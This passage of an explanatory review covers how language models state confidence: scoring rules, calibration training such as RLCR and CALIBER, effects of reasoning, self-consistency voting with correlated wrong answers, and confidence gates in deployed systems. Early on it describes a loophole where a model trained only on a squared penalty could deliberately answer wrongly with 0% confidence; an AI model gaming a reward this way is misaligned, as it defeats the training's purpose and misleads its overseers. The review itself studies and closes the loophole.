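The second term doesn't contain $p$, so the stated number can affect only the first, which is smallest when $p = q$. The best policy is therefore to state the true probability. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 if the stated confidence is 70%, 0.25 if it is 50% and 0.30 if it is 100%.

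The square is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between $p$ and $c$, the expected loss would be

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lvert p-c\rvert\big] = q(1-p) + (1-q)p = q + (1-2q)\,p$$

For any $q$ above one half, the expected penalty falls as $p$ rises, so the best policy is to claim certainty. In the example, the expected penalty is 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

The squared penalty has a loophole of its own if training uses nothing else. The leftover term $q(1-q)$ is zero when $q$ is 0, so a model could give an absurd answer on purpose, state 0% confidence and pay nothing. Adding the ordinary reward for right answers closes the loophole. With a reward of $c + 1 - (p-c)^2$, a model that states its confidence honestly can expect

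$$q + 1 - q(1-q) = 1 + q^2$$

This always increases with $q$. A deliberately wrong answer earns 1, while an honest attempt with a 70% chance earns 1.49.

Mehul Damani and colleagues introduced this combination, which they called RLCR, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). In *CALIBER* (2026), Finlay, Kurien and colleagues applied RLCR and a method of their own to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 30 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested them on mathematics and other subjects. The table shows their results on GPQA Diamond, their only multiple-choice test, with the 7B model first in each cell.

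| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output format only | 35.7% / 54.0% | 0.419 / 0.248 | 0.584 / 0.626 |
| Reward for right answers only | 38.6% / 59.9% | 0.609 / 0.400 | 0.503 / 0.503 |
| RLCR | 38.7% / 42.8% | 0.149 / 0.130 | 0.601 / 0.618 |
| CALIBER | 38.2% / 58.0% | 0.093 / 0.025 | 0.585 / 0.731 |

Rewarding only right answers made both models slightly more accurate and much more overconfident. Their ECEs almost equal their error rates, so they must have stated close to 100% confidence for nearly every answer. Reinforcement learning makes every part of a correct reply more likely, including any confidence stated at the end, which may be how the models learned to state 100% so often.

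RLCR corrected most of this miscalibration. In mathematics, its own domain, it reduced the ECE relative to format training alone, from 0.208 to 0.092 for the 7B model and from 0.137 to 0.029 for the 30B model. On GPQA, however, the 30B model's accuracy was 42.8% after RLCR, compared with 54.0% after format training. This loss may not be typical of the method, because Finlay and colleagues re-ran a simplified version under their own settings.

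CALIBER trains a model to state its confidence before reasoning and again after answering, with a different target each time. The first target is the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeed, because the outcome of a particular attempt can't be known before the reasoning. If five of eight attempts are right, the target is 0.625 for all eight. The second target is 1 if that attempt's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To test this pairing, Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets. The 30B model's ECE on GPQA was then 0.143 instead of 0.025, but the swap made almost no difference for the 7B model on mathematics.

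CALIBER helped the two model sizes differently on GPQA. The 30B model's stated confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.731. The 7B model's stated confidence fell, which is useful, but its AUROC did not change. Its Brier score of 0.246 is slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have had by stating 38.2%, its average accuracy, for every question.

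After training, the 7B model's second confidence on the three tests outside mathematics averaged 5 points higher than its first when the answer was right and 3.6 points lower when it was wrong. Calibration was still poor on SimpleQA, the hardest of those tests, where both models got only about 5% of the questions right and had ECEs of 0.296 and 0.399 even with CALIBER.

Training for correct answers ruined the Cohere models' stated confidence, which is in some tension with Yoon and colleagues' finding that models specially trained in reasoning stated their confidence more accurately. This may be because the Cohere models had to state a confidence in every training reply, so the reward could distort the numbers directly. The models that Yoon and colleagues tested probably hadn't practised stating confidence during their reasoning training, and gave a number only when a prompt asked for one.

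### Why some studies find improvement and others harm

The largest difference between Yoon and colleagues' study and Fu and colleagues' is probably how they measured confidence. Fu and colleagues used the probability of the answer letter, which is high once the reasoning trace has named an option, even if the trace expressed doubts earlier. Kumaran tested Qwen3 235B on MMLU-Pro and found both effects in that one model. With thinking on, its stated confidence was much better calibrated, but its option probability lost most of its value for identifying mistakes.

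The kind of trace is a second difference, but it probably can't replace the first as an explanation. The step-by-step prompt that Fu and colleagues gave to ordinary models tends to produce a straight line of argument, and Yoon and colleagues found that stated confidence doesn't improve along such traces either. Considering alternatives seems to help stated confidence, but not option probability. Welch and colleagues found that a Thinking model's answer probabilities were worse at ranking its answers than the ordinary version's direct ones on all four of their question sets.

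It also matters whether a study scores all the answers or only the wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1 got 82 of the 86 logic puzzles right with an average confidence of 99.7%. Its average confidence on the four wrong answers must have been at least about 94%, even if it stated 100% for every right one. DeepSeek-V3 got 56 puzzles wrong, and its average confidence over all its answers was 64%. By the ECE, R1 was much better calibrated than V3, but someone looking only at the mistakes might well conclude the opposite.

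Findings on how the amount of reasoning affects calibration are harder to reconcile. Yoon and colleagues found that calibration improves until a trace naturally ends, but not reliably after that. Mei and colleagues similarly found that more reasoning effort improved both calibration and accuracy on GPQA. But on factual questions without options, Yoon and colleagues found that calibration improved steadily along the trace, while Mei and colleagues found that it got worse with more effort.

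The format in which models state their confidence may explain part of this. Mei and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare probability, most of their reasoning models also lost their advantage in ECE on NonambigQA. The questions differ as well. Yoon and colleagues' models answered about half of the NonambigQA questions correctly, so comparing a remembered answer with alternatives could reveal that the memory was weak. If a model never learned the fact in question, it has no memory to compare with the alternatives. Testing the same models on both sets of questions, with both confidence formats and several levels of reasoning effort, would show which of these differences matters.

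## Agreement between repeated answers as a measure of confidence

Agreement between repeated answers estimates the probability that a model gives an answer, averaged over its possible reasoning traces. This average can't be seen from a single reasoned answer. But agreement can't reveal a mistake that occurs in every trace, and there is evidence that a model's wrong answers become more alike when it reasons at length.

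### Sampling, voting and cost

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the procedure as a way to get better answers. The model answers the same question $k$ times, with random sampling so that the traces differ, and the most common final answer is used. Agreement is that answer's share of the $k$ answers. The method depends on different lines of sound reasoning leading to the same right answer and mistakes leading to different wrong ones. With 40 traces per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, from 35.8% to 48.3%. On school mathematics problems, answers with higher agreement were more often correct, so Wang and colleagues suggested using agreement as a measure of uncertainty.

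A handful of traces gives only a rough estimate. Suppose a model is equally likely to end with B or C. Agreement over eight traces then averages 0.64 instead of 0.5, because agreement is the share of the most common answer and chance usually puts one answer ahead. Eight identical answers don't prove that the model is certain either, since an answer it gives 10% of the time will be missing from eight traces 43% of the time.

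The main drawback is the extra computation. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B wrote about 9,500 tokens per GPQA Diamond question in tests by Althoubi, so eight traces take about 76,000 tokens. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) reports that voting raised the same model's accuracy in competition mathematics from 68% to 82%, but took 511 extra traces per question. But five or ten traces bring most of the benefit, according to Wang and colleagues. Sampling can also stop as soon as a consensus forms. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, simulated this on stored answers and needed an average of 20 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate.

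### How alike the wrong answers are

Althoubi tested the assumption that mistakes scatter. Suppose a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a question, and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$. The chance that two wrong answers picked at random are the same is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Take a question whose right answer is A, which a model answers eight times.

| | A (right) | B | C | D | $C$ | Winner of the vote |
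|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered mistakes | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | $(2+2+0)/20 = 0.2$ | A |
| Concentrated mistakes | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | $(12+0)/20 = 0.6$ | C |

Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question eight times and is right three times. The most frequent answer wins the vote, and agreement is the share of the eight answers that match it. If no wrong option is chosen more than twice, the right answer wins with an agreement of 0.375. If four of the five mistakes are the same wrong option, that option wins with an agreement of 0.5. In this example, agreement is higher when the vote is wrong, even though the model is right equally often in both cases.

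The study covers 1,171 questions from five tests. Eight model configurations answered each question eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples. Four of the configurations are Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with thinking off and on, so the parameters stay the same when the mode changes. The others are two Olmo reasoning models and two ordinary Gemma models. Three of the tests are open-ended mathematics, and two are multiple-choice. The table gives the Qwen3 results on the multiple-choice tests, with the thinking-off result first in each cell.

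| Test and model | Chance that two wrong answers match | Questions with fewer than half the samples right | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 0.650 / 0.771 | 47.0% / 33.9% | 0.735 / 0.742 |
| GPQA Diamond, 32B | 0.609 / 0.744 | 38.8% / 27.3% | 0.772 / 0.773 |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.601 / 0.748 | 21.4% / 15.0% | 0.852 / 0.723 |
| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.590 / 0.771 | 18.6% / 11.4% | 0.868 / 0.771 |

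Wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match each other when thinking was on, in all ten comparisons (five tests at two model sizes). Even with thinking off, wrong answers were far from random. If a model picked evenly among the three wrong options on GPQA, two wrong answers would match a third of the time.

Models with thinking on make fewer mistakes, and the mistakes that remain may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that a model got wrong at least twice in each mode. The chance of a match still rose in all nine comparisons with enough questions. For Qwen3-8B on GPQA Diamond, it rose from 0.642 to 0.771 on 94 shared questions.

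On the mathematics tests, the models also produced far fewer distinct answers with thinking on. Qwen3-8B produced 339 instead of 522 on a set of 500 problems. This is weaker evidence, since a model that makes fewer mistakes will produce fewer distinct answers anyway.

Althoubi argues that a preference for certain positions can't explain the multiple-choice results, because the parameters and the options are the same in both modes. The argument isn't conclusive, because the same preference could have more influence in one mode than in the other, but there is no obvious reason why long reasoning would strengthen it.

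Even with thinking off, Qwen3-8B wrote about 1,900 tokens per GPQA question, so the experiment compares long, trained reasoning with shorter written reasoning. It can't show whether wrong answers are more alike after reasoning than when the model answers directly.

### Where voting helps and where it backfires

If more than half of a model's samples are right, the vote is right no matter how the wrong answers are distributed. Their distribution can matter only on the other questions, and thinking made those questions less common. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of questions with fewer than half the samples right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, a factor of about 2.7. Most of that drop comes from competition mathematics, where the share fell from about 80% to 17% for Qwen3-8B on one test. On the multiple-choice tests, the share fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.6. These shares also include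 questions where no sample was right, which voting cannot get right.

Althoubi concludes that the two effects roughly cancel. The reasoning models' mistakes are more alike, which makes them harder to correct by voting, but there are fewer of them. On MATH-500, the easiest of the mathematics sets, voting over eight samples instead of using one added 3.5 percentage points to the accuracy of the non-reasoning models and 1.1 points to that of the reasoning models. The reasoning models had fewer mistakes to correct, and voting removed about a quarter of the mistakes in each group. On GPQA Diamond, voting added 5.3 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the non-reasoning models.

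The evidence that similar mistakes harm the vote is only weak. On questions where at least one sample, but fewer than half, were right, the vote was right 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% of the time for the others. The reasoning models had few such questions, so the difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.10$).

Voting can also make a right answer less likely on a particular question. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 reasoned answers to each GPQA Diamond question from two small models without special training in reasoning. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

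Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over 64 samples is almost never right. On a second question, the model gives the right answer 45% of the time and no wrong answer more than 20% of the time, so voting raises accuracy from 45% to nearly 100%. The gain of about 55 percentage points on the second question outweighs the loss of about 30 on the first, so voting raises average accuracy across the two.

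The 56.6% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because it counts any decline, even one from 3% to zero. When a model is right only a third of the time, its most common answer is often wrong, and voting then discards its occasional correct answers. Agreement was a poor guide to whether the most common answer was right. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, that answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% when fewer than half agreed. For Llama the figures were 28.6% and 30.4%, so agreement was not informative, though Llama's accuracy was close to chance throughout.

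Neither of Bahuguna's models had the long trained reasoning that Althoubi switched on, so that kind of reasoning can't have caused their failures. This counts against Althoubi's suggestion that reasoning explains Bahuguna's result by concentrating mistakes.

### The limit set by lucky guesses

With thinking on, the AUROC of agreement stayed almost the same on GPQA Diamond but fell on MMLU-Pro, from 0.852 to 0.723 for Qwen3-8B. In vision-language models, prompted reasoning usually made agreement better at ranking answers and option probability worse. Those models started from direct answers, which may explain the difference. The fall on MMLU-Pro may also be partly because thinking corrects mainly the mistakes on which the samples disagreed, leaving mistakes that are harder to detect from agreement.

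Lucky guesses limit the AUROC on a multiple-choice test too. A model that guesses correctly has no more reason for confidence than one that guesses incorrectly, so its own output can't separate the two cases. Althoubi turns this into a formula. Let $a$ be accuracy and $c$ the chance that a blind guess is right. If the model knows the answer to a fraction $K$ of the questions and guesses evenly on the others, then $a = K + (1-K)c$, which gives

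$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

The best possible AUROC is then

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)c}{a}$$

Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions right, counting only replies that matched an option. With four options, the chance of guessing correctly is $c = 0.25$, so the share of questions answered from knowledge is $K = 0.136/0.75 = 0.181$. Out of 1,000 such questions, the model would answer 181 from knowledge and guess on 819, getting about 205 of the guesses right. So 47% of its right answers come from knowledge and 53% from luck. An ideal confidence score ranks every known answer above every wrong one, but a lucky guess outranks a wrong one only half the time. The maximum AUROC is therefore $0.47 + 0.53/2$, or about 0.735. The model's agreement had an AUROC of 0.605, which is poor compared with 1 but less so compared with 0.735.

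The ceiling explains much less for stronger models. Qwen3-8B with thinking on had a ceiling of 0.902 on GPQA Diamond and an observed AUROC of 0.742. In all 16 combinations of model and multiple-choice test, the AUROC of agreement was at least 0.094 below the ceiling.

The formula isn't a strict limit, though, because it assumes that a model guesses evenly whenever it doesn't know the answer. A model with a firm misconception picks the same wrong option every time, so it never gets that question right by luck. If Gemma knew 38.6% of the answers and had firm misconceptions about all the rest, a perfect outside detector of misconceptions could reach an AUROC of 1, but agreement couldn't, because it would be just as high for the misconceptions as for the known answers.

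### Weighting the votes

A vote could give more weight to traces that seem more trustworthy. Wang and colleagues weighted each answer by the average probability of its tokens and got 74.1% accuracy on school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for a plain vote. The model assigned about the same probability to all its traces.

Althoubi tested six signals for weighting votes, including trace length and the log-probability of the answer, plus a learned combination of all six. Across eight models and five tests, none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote after correction for multiple comparisons. Without the correction, only five passed the usual significance threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

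The earlier result about answer probability also appears in the learned combination, which gives each signal a weight. The weight is positive if higher values of the signal go with right answers after accounting for the other signals.

| Weight on answer log-probability | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.129 | −0.176 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.080 | −0.379 |

At 8B, the weight on log-probability was positive with thinking off and negative with it on, meaning that among answers with the same agreement, length and other signals, the more probable ones were more often right without thinking and more often wrong with it. At 32B, the weight was negative in both modes. Althoubi's explanation is that the log-probability after a long trace measures how firmly the trace has committed to an answer, and that firmer commitment is a bad sign when the answer is wrong. This fits implicit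 answer conditioning, but the evidence is weak because the weights come from a single fit on mathematics problems without options, with no margins of error. A weight can also turn negative when two signals overlap and the combination uses one to correct the other, so more probable answers may not be more often wrong overall.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, found that weighting did help. They had nine ordinary models check each of their own answers, and they weighted each answer's vote by the resulting P(True). With ten samples per question, the weighted vote was 1.1% more accurate in relative terms than a plain vote, which needed 18.6 samples on average to match it. Their four test sets, including MMLU-Pro, have about 17,000 questions in all. Althoubi's sets have between 83 and 500 questions each, too few to detect such a small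 gain reliably, so the two results don't conflict.

Weighting answers by confidence requires confidence that differs between right and wrong answers to *the same question*, which calibration and the usual AUROC don't measure. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% on hard ones. If it gives every easy answer a confidence of 0.95 and every hard one 0.05, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing among several answers to one question. In their tests, a simple yes-or-no rating had the lowest ECE after temperature scaling. But given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right one higher only 52.2% of the time, compared with 62.3% for P(True).

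Bahuguna found the same pattern in the answer-letter probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B. Across questions, 82% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones had a log-probability at least 10 above that of the next letter. Within a question, right and wrong answers showed no detectable difference. Even in samples that contradicted the majority, the model typically favored its chosen letter over the next option by odds of hundreds of millions to one. This result, from a text-only model, matches the earlier example in which ten traces split six to four but each ended in near certainty.

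Althoubi didn't test discarding weak traces, the approach in *Deep Think with Confidence*. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with 128 traces per question, such methods changed the outcome of a plain vote only slightly unless they kept just a tenth of the traces.

### When every answer is wrong in the same way

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a mistake *self-consistent* when the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They counted these mistakes on science and trivia questions without answer options, in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent mistakes than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. The share of mistakes that repeated sampling can't detect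 therefore grew with model size.

For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, a score based on how much the sampled answers differed in meaning had an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting inconsistent mistakes and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. The second figure follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent mistake, since no right answer can have higher agreement than a unanimous wrong one. The declines in other methods are more informative, with P(True) falling from 0.76 to 0.63 and a probe trained on the model's activations falling from 0.92 to 0.79.

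High agreement on wrong answers is also common on GPQA Diamond. Ding collected 265,000 samples that 53 students on a graduate course had drawn from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. For the full GPT-4.1, agreement was at least 0.8 on 77% of its GPQA results, and the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. The students wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. But when Ding repeated the test on 48 questions with a recorded version, GPT-4.1 again had higher average agreement than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini (0.89 against 0.82), although the two were equally accurate.

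Asking for step-by-step reasoning made agreement a somewhat better measure of confidence. For GPT-4.1 mini, it reduced the error rate among answers with high agreement from 39% to 28%, and the ECE of agreement from 0.30 to 0.22. Average agreement hardly changed, so most of the improvement must have come from better accuracy.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to study where the agreement on wrong answers comes from. They estimated how strongly a model favoured each wrong option on a question, then simulated independent votes with those preferences. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in GPT-4.1's wrong votes on GPQA, and nearly all of it in five open-weight models. Separate samples from one prompt can't influence each other, so fixed preferences should explain all of the agreement. The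 remainder for GPT-4.1 may reflect the students' different prompts. Taking more samples measures a model's preference more precisely but doesn't show whether the preferred answer is correct.

Some of a model's preference for an answer is a preference for its position. If the options stay in the same order, a habit of avoiding one letter affects every sample. Ding gave 48 GPQA questions to GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini in the original order and in two random ones. Both models chose D on only about 15% of questions, although the right answers were spread evenly over the letters in the original order. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in all three orders on 35% of questions. Its accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, which could be chance with so few questions. Familiarity with the published version of the test might explain such a fall, but avoiding D wouldn't, since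 that would lower accuracy about as much in the original order.

If a model tends to choose options by their position, shuffling the options before each sample would make its answers disagree. Shuffling adds little computation, since measuring agreement already requires a new trace for each sample.

Shuffling the options can't expose a mistake about the content. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) altered financial exam questions in ten ways, such as reordering the options, rewording the question or translating it, and gave them to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. 60% of the wrong answers had a consistency score of 0.8 or more, and 78% of those were identical in every variant. This tests whether an answer stays the same when the question is altered, which is different from repeating the question unchanged.

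Consistency still helped predict whether an answer was correct. The reported counts imply that about 6% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the others. Most mistakes were in the highly consistent group largely because it contained about 90% of all answers.

A second model can catch some unanimous mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding a probe on another model's activations. Models share more mistakes when they choose from a short list. Among GPQA questions that GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got wrong, the two chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 with Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 of 14 with Sonnet 4.6 and 6 of 12 with Opus 4.7. All four models missed six of the 46 questions they had in common. On one of those six, every model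 answered D and the key listed B, so the key may be wrong.

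## What overconfident wrong answers do in deployed systems

People often use language models to pick a label from a short list. A clinic might have a model sort patients' messages into urgent and routine, and a website might have one label posts as safe or unsafe. Models also mark other models' answers as pass or fail, and choose which of several tools to call. In each case a program can read the probability of the chosen label, as it would read the probability of A, B, C or D on a multiple-choice question.

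Reasoning probably inflates label probabilities in these tasks for the same reason it inflates option probabilities on exams. A trace that ends with "so this post is unsafe" makes the label "unsafe" easy to predict, whether or not the post is unsafe. The size of the effect is harder to predict from exam results. An exam has one right option per question, but a moderation queue may contain one unsafe post in a hundred, and a patient's message may fit none of the categories. Mistakes on an exam also count equally, whereas putting a heart attack in the routine queue is much worse than putting a cold in the urgent one. Live cases have no answer key, so operators learn the error rate only by checking a sample by hand.

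### A confidence gate on 1,000 cases

A common design is to accept answers above some confidence automatically and have a person check the rest. In a hypothetical example, a system handles 1,000 cases and accepts an answer automatically when the model gives its chosen option a probability above 0.9.

| | Direct answers | Reasoned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 150 |
| Answers above the gate | 600 | 900 |
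| Wrong answers above the gate | 40 | 110 |
| Error rate above the gate | 6.7% | 12.2% |
| Answers a person checks | 400 | 100 |

Reasoning prevents 50 errors, but 70 more errors go unchecked than with direct answering. If the checkers correct every error they see, 110 errors remain with reasoning, compared with 40 with direct answering.

Direct answering also needs 300 more checks. If an unchecked error is as bad as having to do $k$ checks, the total loss, measured in checks, is $40k + 400$ for direct answers and $110k + 100$ for reasoned ones. Direct answering is better only when $k$ is above 300/70, or about 4.3. $k$ is probably above that for a missed heart attack but not for a misfiled invoice.

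The result also depends on how good the checkers are. If they catch a fraction $q$ of the errors they see, $40 + 160(1-q)$ mistakes remain with direct answers and $110 + 40(1-q)$ with reasoned ones. Reasoned answering leaves fewer mistakes when $q$ is below 0.42, even with the gate.

### Content moderation with reasoning off and on

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison at Apple. Their models had to decide whether a message was unsafe, or whether an answer contained claims its source text didn't support. The second task is a form of grading. For each mode, the researchers set the threshold so that the model flagged at most 1% of the harmless items, then measured recall, the share of harmful items it caught.

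Reasoning generally improved accuracy, but it made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for moderation, miss more unsafe items at a strict threshold. When at most 1% of safe items could be flagged, the model caught 40.0% of unsafe items without reasoning and 13.8% with it. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 76.9% with reasoning but also flagged 15.3% of safe items. On a site with 1,000 unsafe posts among 100,000, the default threshold would produce about 15,000 false alarms. The strict threshold would produce at most 990, but the model would catch only 400 unsafe posts without reasoning or 138 with it.

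Recall must have fallen because the ranking got worse among the highest scores, where some harmless items now scored higher than most of the harmful ones. A general rise in confidence can't explain the fall, because each mode had its own threshold.

Fine-tuning probably accounts for much of this gap. Chegini and colleagues report that fine-tuning lowered recall by 15.7% with reasoning and raised it by 8.2% without. If these are percentage points, the original Llama model's recall was nearly the same with reasoning (about 30%) as without (about 32%). But the reasoning model QwQ-32B, which had no moderation training, also had lower recall with reasoning (16.8%) than without (30.6%).

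In one of the traces that ended in a false alarm, the probability of "unsafe" for a harmless message rose from 9% to 99%. Traces selected because they ended in a false alarm are likely to show such a rise, so this is weaker evidence than the recall figures.

Reasoning had the opposite effect on stated confidence. With QwQ-32B, it raised recall from 10.0% to 15.5%, still below the figures for label probability. On several sets of questions, recall was zero at the strict threshold, probably because the model stated too few different confidence values to allow a precise cutoff.

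### Coverage, risk and where to put the threshold

A system with a gate answers only some questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls the fraction it answers *coverage* and the error rate among those answers *selective risk*. In the gate example, direct answering has 60% coverage and 6.7% selective risk, while reasoned answering has 90% coverage and 12.2% selective risk. Raising the confidence threshold reduces coverage, and it also reduces selective risk if correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

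The example compares the two modes at different coverage, so it doesn't show which ranks its answers better. Suppose the operator raises the threshold for reasoned answers until only 600 pass. With a good ranking, fewer than 40 of them might be wrong, and reasoning would then be better with the same number of checks. If the ranking above 0.9 is no better than random, about 73 errors remain ($110 \times 600/900$). But if the software returns a probability of exactly 1 for 700 answers, no threshold can let through just 600.

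A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well a gate that keeps only its confident answers will work. *Jev-ToM* (2026) reports the option probabilities of a model called Jev on two tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Jev's overall error rates on the two tests were almost the same, 40.0% and 40.9%. When only the most confident half of its answers were kept, the error rate fell to 23.3% on one test but only to 35.3% on the other.

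An operator who switches reasoning on therefore has to set the threshold again, using graded cases answered in the new mode. As Ding and colleagues' corrections showed, the same raw probability is much less reliable after reasoning. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong takes about 300 graded, accepted answers with no mistakes, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$.

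Temperature scaling can correct the level of confidence, but Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* that it can't fix the ranking of answers by confidence when there are only two labels, as in moderation. They instead trained small models directly on the answer probabilities after reasoning. At a 20% error rate, this raised coverage (the share of questions answered) on MMLU-Pro by 12 to 38 percentage points.

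Some systems answer directly when they are confident and reason only about the other cases. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) distinguishes the calibration of single predictions from the calibration of such a system's final answers. The cases the system reasons about are mostly hard, so a correction fitted to reasoned answers on all cases may leave its confidence too high on these.

### A score based on answering or abstaining

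Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a score for confidence that comes from the decision to answer or abstain. A right answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. A wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the user's threshold. At $t = 0.5$ a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, and at $t = 0.9$ it costs nine times as much. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected value is

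$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. At the cost implied by a threshold of 0.9, the direct answers above the gate in the earlier example earn $560 - 9 \times 40 = 200$, while the reasoned ones lose 200 ($790 - 9 \times 110$).

The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) averages over all thresholds from 0 to 1, because users differ in how much a mistake costs them. The system answers whenever its confidence $s$ is at least $t$. A right answer therefore scores $s$, and a wrong one scores

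$$-\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s)$$

| Confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | −5.91 |

One wrong answer given with 0.99 confidence cancels four right answers given with 0.90. The expected score is highest when the model's confidence equals its true probability of being right. A model that always abstains scores 0, so a negative BAS means that, averaged over the thresholds, users would do better to ignore the model than to follow its confidence. In the first section's example of 100 questions, BAS would fall from 0.23 for the direct answers to −0.10 for the reasoned ones, even though accuracy rose from 60% to 65%.

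Wu and colleagues scored the stated confidence of twelve models on MedQA (a multiple-choice medical exam), SimpleQA, and AIME (a mathematics competition).

| Model | MedQA (accuracy / BAS) | SimpleQA (accuracy / BAS) | AIME (accuracy / BAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1% / 0.76 | 29.9% / −0.48 | 66.7% / 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.8% / 0.76 | 17.6% / −0.63 | 65.0% / 0.24 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91.0% / 0.74 | 12.0% / −0.66 | 75.0% / 0.57 |
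| GPT-4o | 91.3% / 0.70 | 21.4% / −1.30 | 11.7% / −5.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.0% / 0.57 | 19.4% / −2.97 | 8.3% / −3.81 |

All twelve models had a positive score on the multiple-choice exam and a negative one on SimpleQA. GPT-4o got more SimpleQA questions right than GPT-oss-120B but scored worse, because it gave its wrong answers with more confidence. The study doesn't compare the same model with reasoning on and off, and newer models have overtaken the ones it classes as frontier.

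Models with similar ECE can have very different BAS. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same ECE (68.1% and 68.8%) and ranking quality, but their BAS was −2.97 and −1.26. More of Llama's wrong answers had confidence very close to 1. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), agents also had large negative scores because stated confidence and agreement were both close to their maximum on failed tasks.

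The steep penalty is also a weakness of the score. A wrong answer given with 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so researchers have to round that confidence down. The answer then loses 5.9 points if they round to 99.9% and 8.2 points if they round to 99.99%. Scores as low as GPT-4o's on AIME may depend partly on how researchers round.

Asking for three candidate answers with probabilities raised Llama's SimpleQA score from −2.97 to −0.25. Correcting its confidence with isotonic regression raised the score to 0.024, slightly above the 0.020 that a model would get if it were right 19.4% of the time and always stated 19.4% confidence. The correction stopped the confidence from doing harm, but didn't make it much use for choosing which answers to trust.

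### Medical questions

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a gate would work on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Nine models each answered with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, without reasoning. Stated confidence was almost always above 80. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 to 0.70, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for option probability.

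For each model, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Their rates for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the nine models at 89%, give the following results per 1,000 questions.

| Gate for GPT-4o | Answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Wrong answers that it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option probability | about 717 | about 14 | about 96 |
| Stated confidence | about 616 | about 29 | about 81 |

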